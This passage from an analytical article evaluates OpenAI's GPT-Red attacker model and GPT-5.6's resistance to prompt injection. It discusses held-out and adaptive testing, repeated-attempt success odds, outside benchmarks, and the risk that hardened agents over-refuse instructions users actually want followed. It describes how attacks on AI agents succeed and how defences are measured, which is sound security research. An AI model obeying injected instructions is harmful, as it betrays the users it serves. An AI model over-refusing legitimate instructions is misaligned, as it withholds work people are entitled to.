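| The strongest held-out attacks, plus unfamiliar datasets and coding tasks | GPT-5.6 resists between just over 50% and 89% |
| Human-written attacks from the 2025 competition | GPT-5.6 resists 100%, after correction of one grading error |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | GPT-5.6 resists 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

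The held-out attacks were much more successful because OpenAI had selected them for difficulty. It ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one dataset from each area, and all the agentic coding tasks, out of training. Resisting more than half of these attacks is good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned something general. But on the worst of these tests, nearly half the attacks still appeared to succeed, though errors in labelling and grading may account for some of these apparent successes.

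MIT Technology Review also reports that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time against GPT-5 but less than 23% of the time against GPT-5.6. These models differ in more ways than their exposure to GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 may be more robust partly because it is more capable in general. A version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks would have been a better comparison, but OpenAI doesn't report results for one.

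The effect on ordinary use is even less clear. An agent that over-refuses may ignore instructions that the user wants it to follow. Someone who asks an agent to install a program, for example, probably wants it to follow the steps in the program's manual, even though they come from an outside file. OpenAI says it tested for over-refusal and found normal capabilities unaffected, but neither the paper nor the post gives figures. Making the defender finish its task should prevent the crudest kinds of refusal, but AdvGame also rewarded useful answers, and its Llama defender still answered far fewer harmless prompts than before.

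### Many attempts at the same target

A low success rate per attempt may still leave a system easy to break, because attackers can try again. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, in OpenAI's tests. If each attempt succeeds with probability *a*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

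1 − (1 − a)^k.

With *a* at 3.77%, this chance is 32% after ten attempts and 98% after a hundred. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* warns that a sizable number of attacks would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. Some targets are much harder than others, so real attempts are not independent and the risk usually rises more slowly than the formula suggests.

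This also means that the 84% success rate against GPT-5.1 cannot be compared directly with the rate of under 4% against GPT-5.6. The first is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful attack, while the second is an average over individual attempts. The two measures can differ greatly for the same model. When Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 5 against an adaptive attacker in coding tasks, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

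### A rival's test of GPT-5.6

OpenAI built GPT-Red, trained GPT-5.6 and designed most of the tests, so outside results are especially important. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes some from a newer benchmark based on human red-teaming. Anthropic and other developers built the benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan and British and American government institutes. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that the organisers chose because they tended to work on several models.

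On this benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 20.0% chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 had resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, but it was vulnerable to this newer set.

The less capable versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, did worse than Sol on the benchmark but slightly better in OpenAI's own tests:

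| Version | Success rate per attempt, OpenAI's indirect tests | Chance of success within 15 attempts, outside benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

One possible explanation is that Terra and Luna learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack without becoming as robust to other styles. The tests also use different scenarios, which alone could change the order.

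Anthropic helped build this test and has an obvious interest in its own models winning. However, it tested the Claude models without additional safeguards, while its rivals' public services may have had some, so that part of the procedure did not favour Claude. The small gain over GPT-5.5 suggests that the largest attacker yet added little protection against these particular attacks. It does not measure the effect of the whole method, because OpenAI had already used earlier attackers in training GPT-5.5.

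There is less evidence about newer models. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. If the tests are comparable with those for GPT-5.6, indirect attacks still succeed about three-quarters as often as they did against that model. These figures again come from OpenAI's own tests, and Cross is a secondary source for them. PromptArmor, a security company, claims in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks have succeeded against frontier models from every provider, but it has a commercial reason to emphasise such results.

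### Would a newly trained attacker break GPT-5.6?

The benchmark in Anthropic's system card uses stored attacks, so it can't measure how well GPT-5.6 resists an attacker that adapts to it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and colleagues, argued for adaptive testing and reported that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Nasr later co-wrote the GPT-Red paper.

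OpenAI's test on the competition scenarios is partly adaptive. GPT-Red can try its attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, and GPT-5.6 has none of the additional safeguards it would have in a product. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and its weights stayed fixed during the test. OpenAI could run a more severe test, like the one that exposed weaknesses in KataGo's defences, by freezing GPT-5.6 and continuing to train GPT-Red against it. If GPT-Red's success rate were still low after that training, it would be much stronger evidence of robustness.

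OpenAI expects a "flywheel" in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker, which in turn makes the next model more robust. Its post already reports that larger training runs found new threats to existing models, and that further training made models more robust to them. But an attacker that almost never succeeds learns little from its rewards. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, so an attacker would need about 2,000 attempts on average for one success. Feedback from the trial attacks and a population that includes weaker defenders should help, but the paper doesn't show how progress changes as success becomes this rare.

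More training of the same kind would also leave some areas thinly covered. OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. VentureBeat reports that when Promptfoo independently tested the older GPT-5.2, the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations. GPT-5.6 may be better, but GPT-Red's results with single injections don't show that it is. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

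### Who can use the attacker

To train a defender this way, OpenAI had to build a model very good at breaking into AI systems. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, unlike Self-RedTeam, where one model learns both roles. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that it won't release GPT-Red and is confident that any copy would be weaker. Its researchers had worked on the model for more than a year, with access to enormous amounts of compute. One of them, Christopher Choquette-Choo, said that training such an attacker is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do".

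That is probably true of an equally strong attacker, but a criminal may need only a weaker model to attack an older system or a poorly protected product. An ordinary GPT-5.5 already did much better than people when it could test its attacks. Keeping GPT-Red private still seems sensible, though it prevents outsiders from repeating OpenAI's tests or using the same attacker on other companies' models. OpenAI could allow such tests without releasing the model by letting an independent institute run it under supervision.
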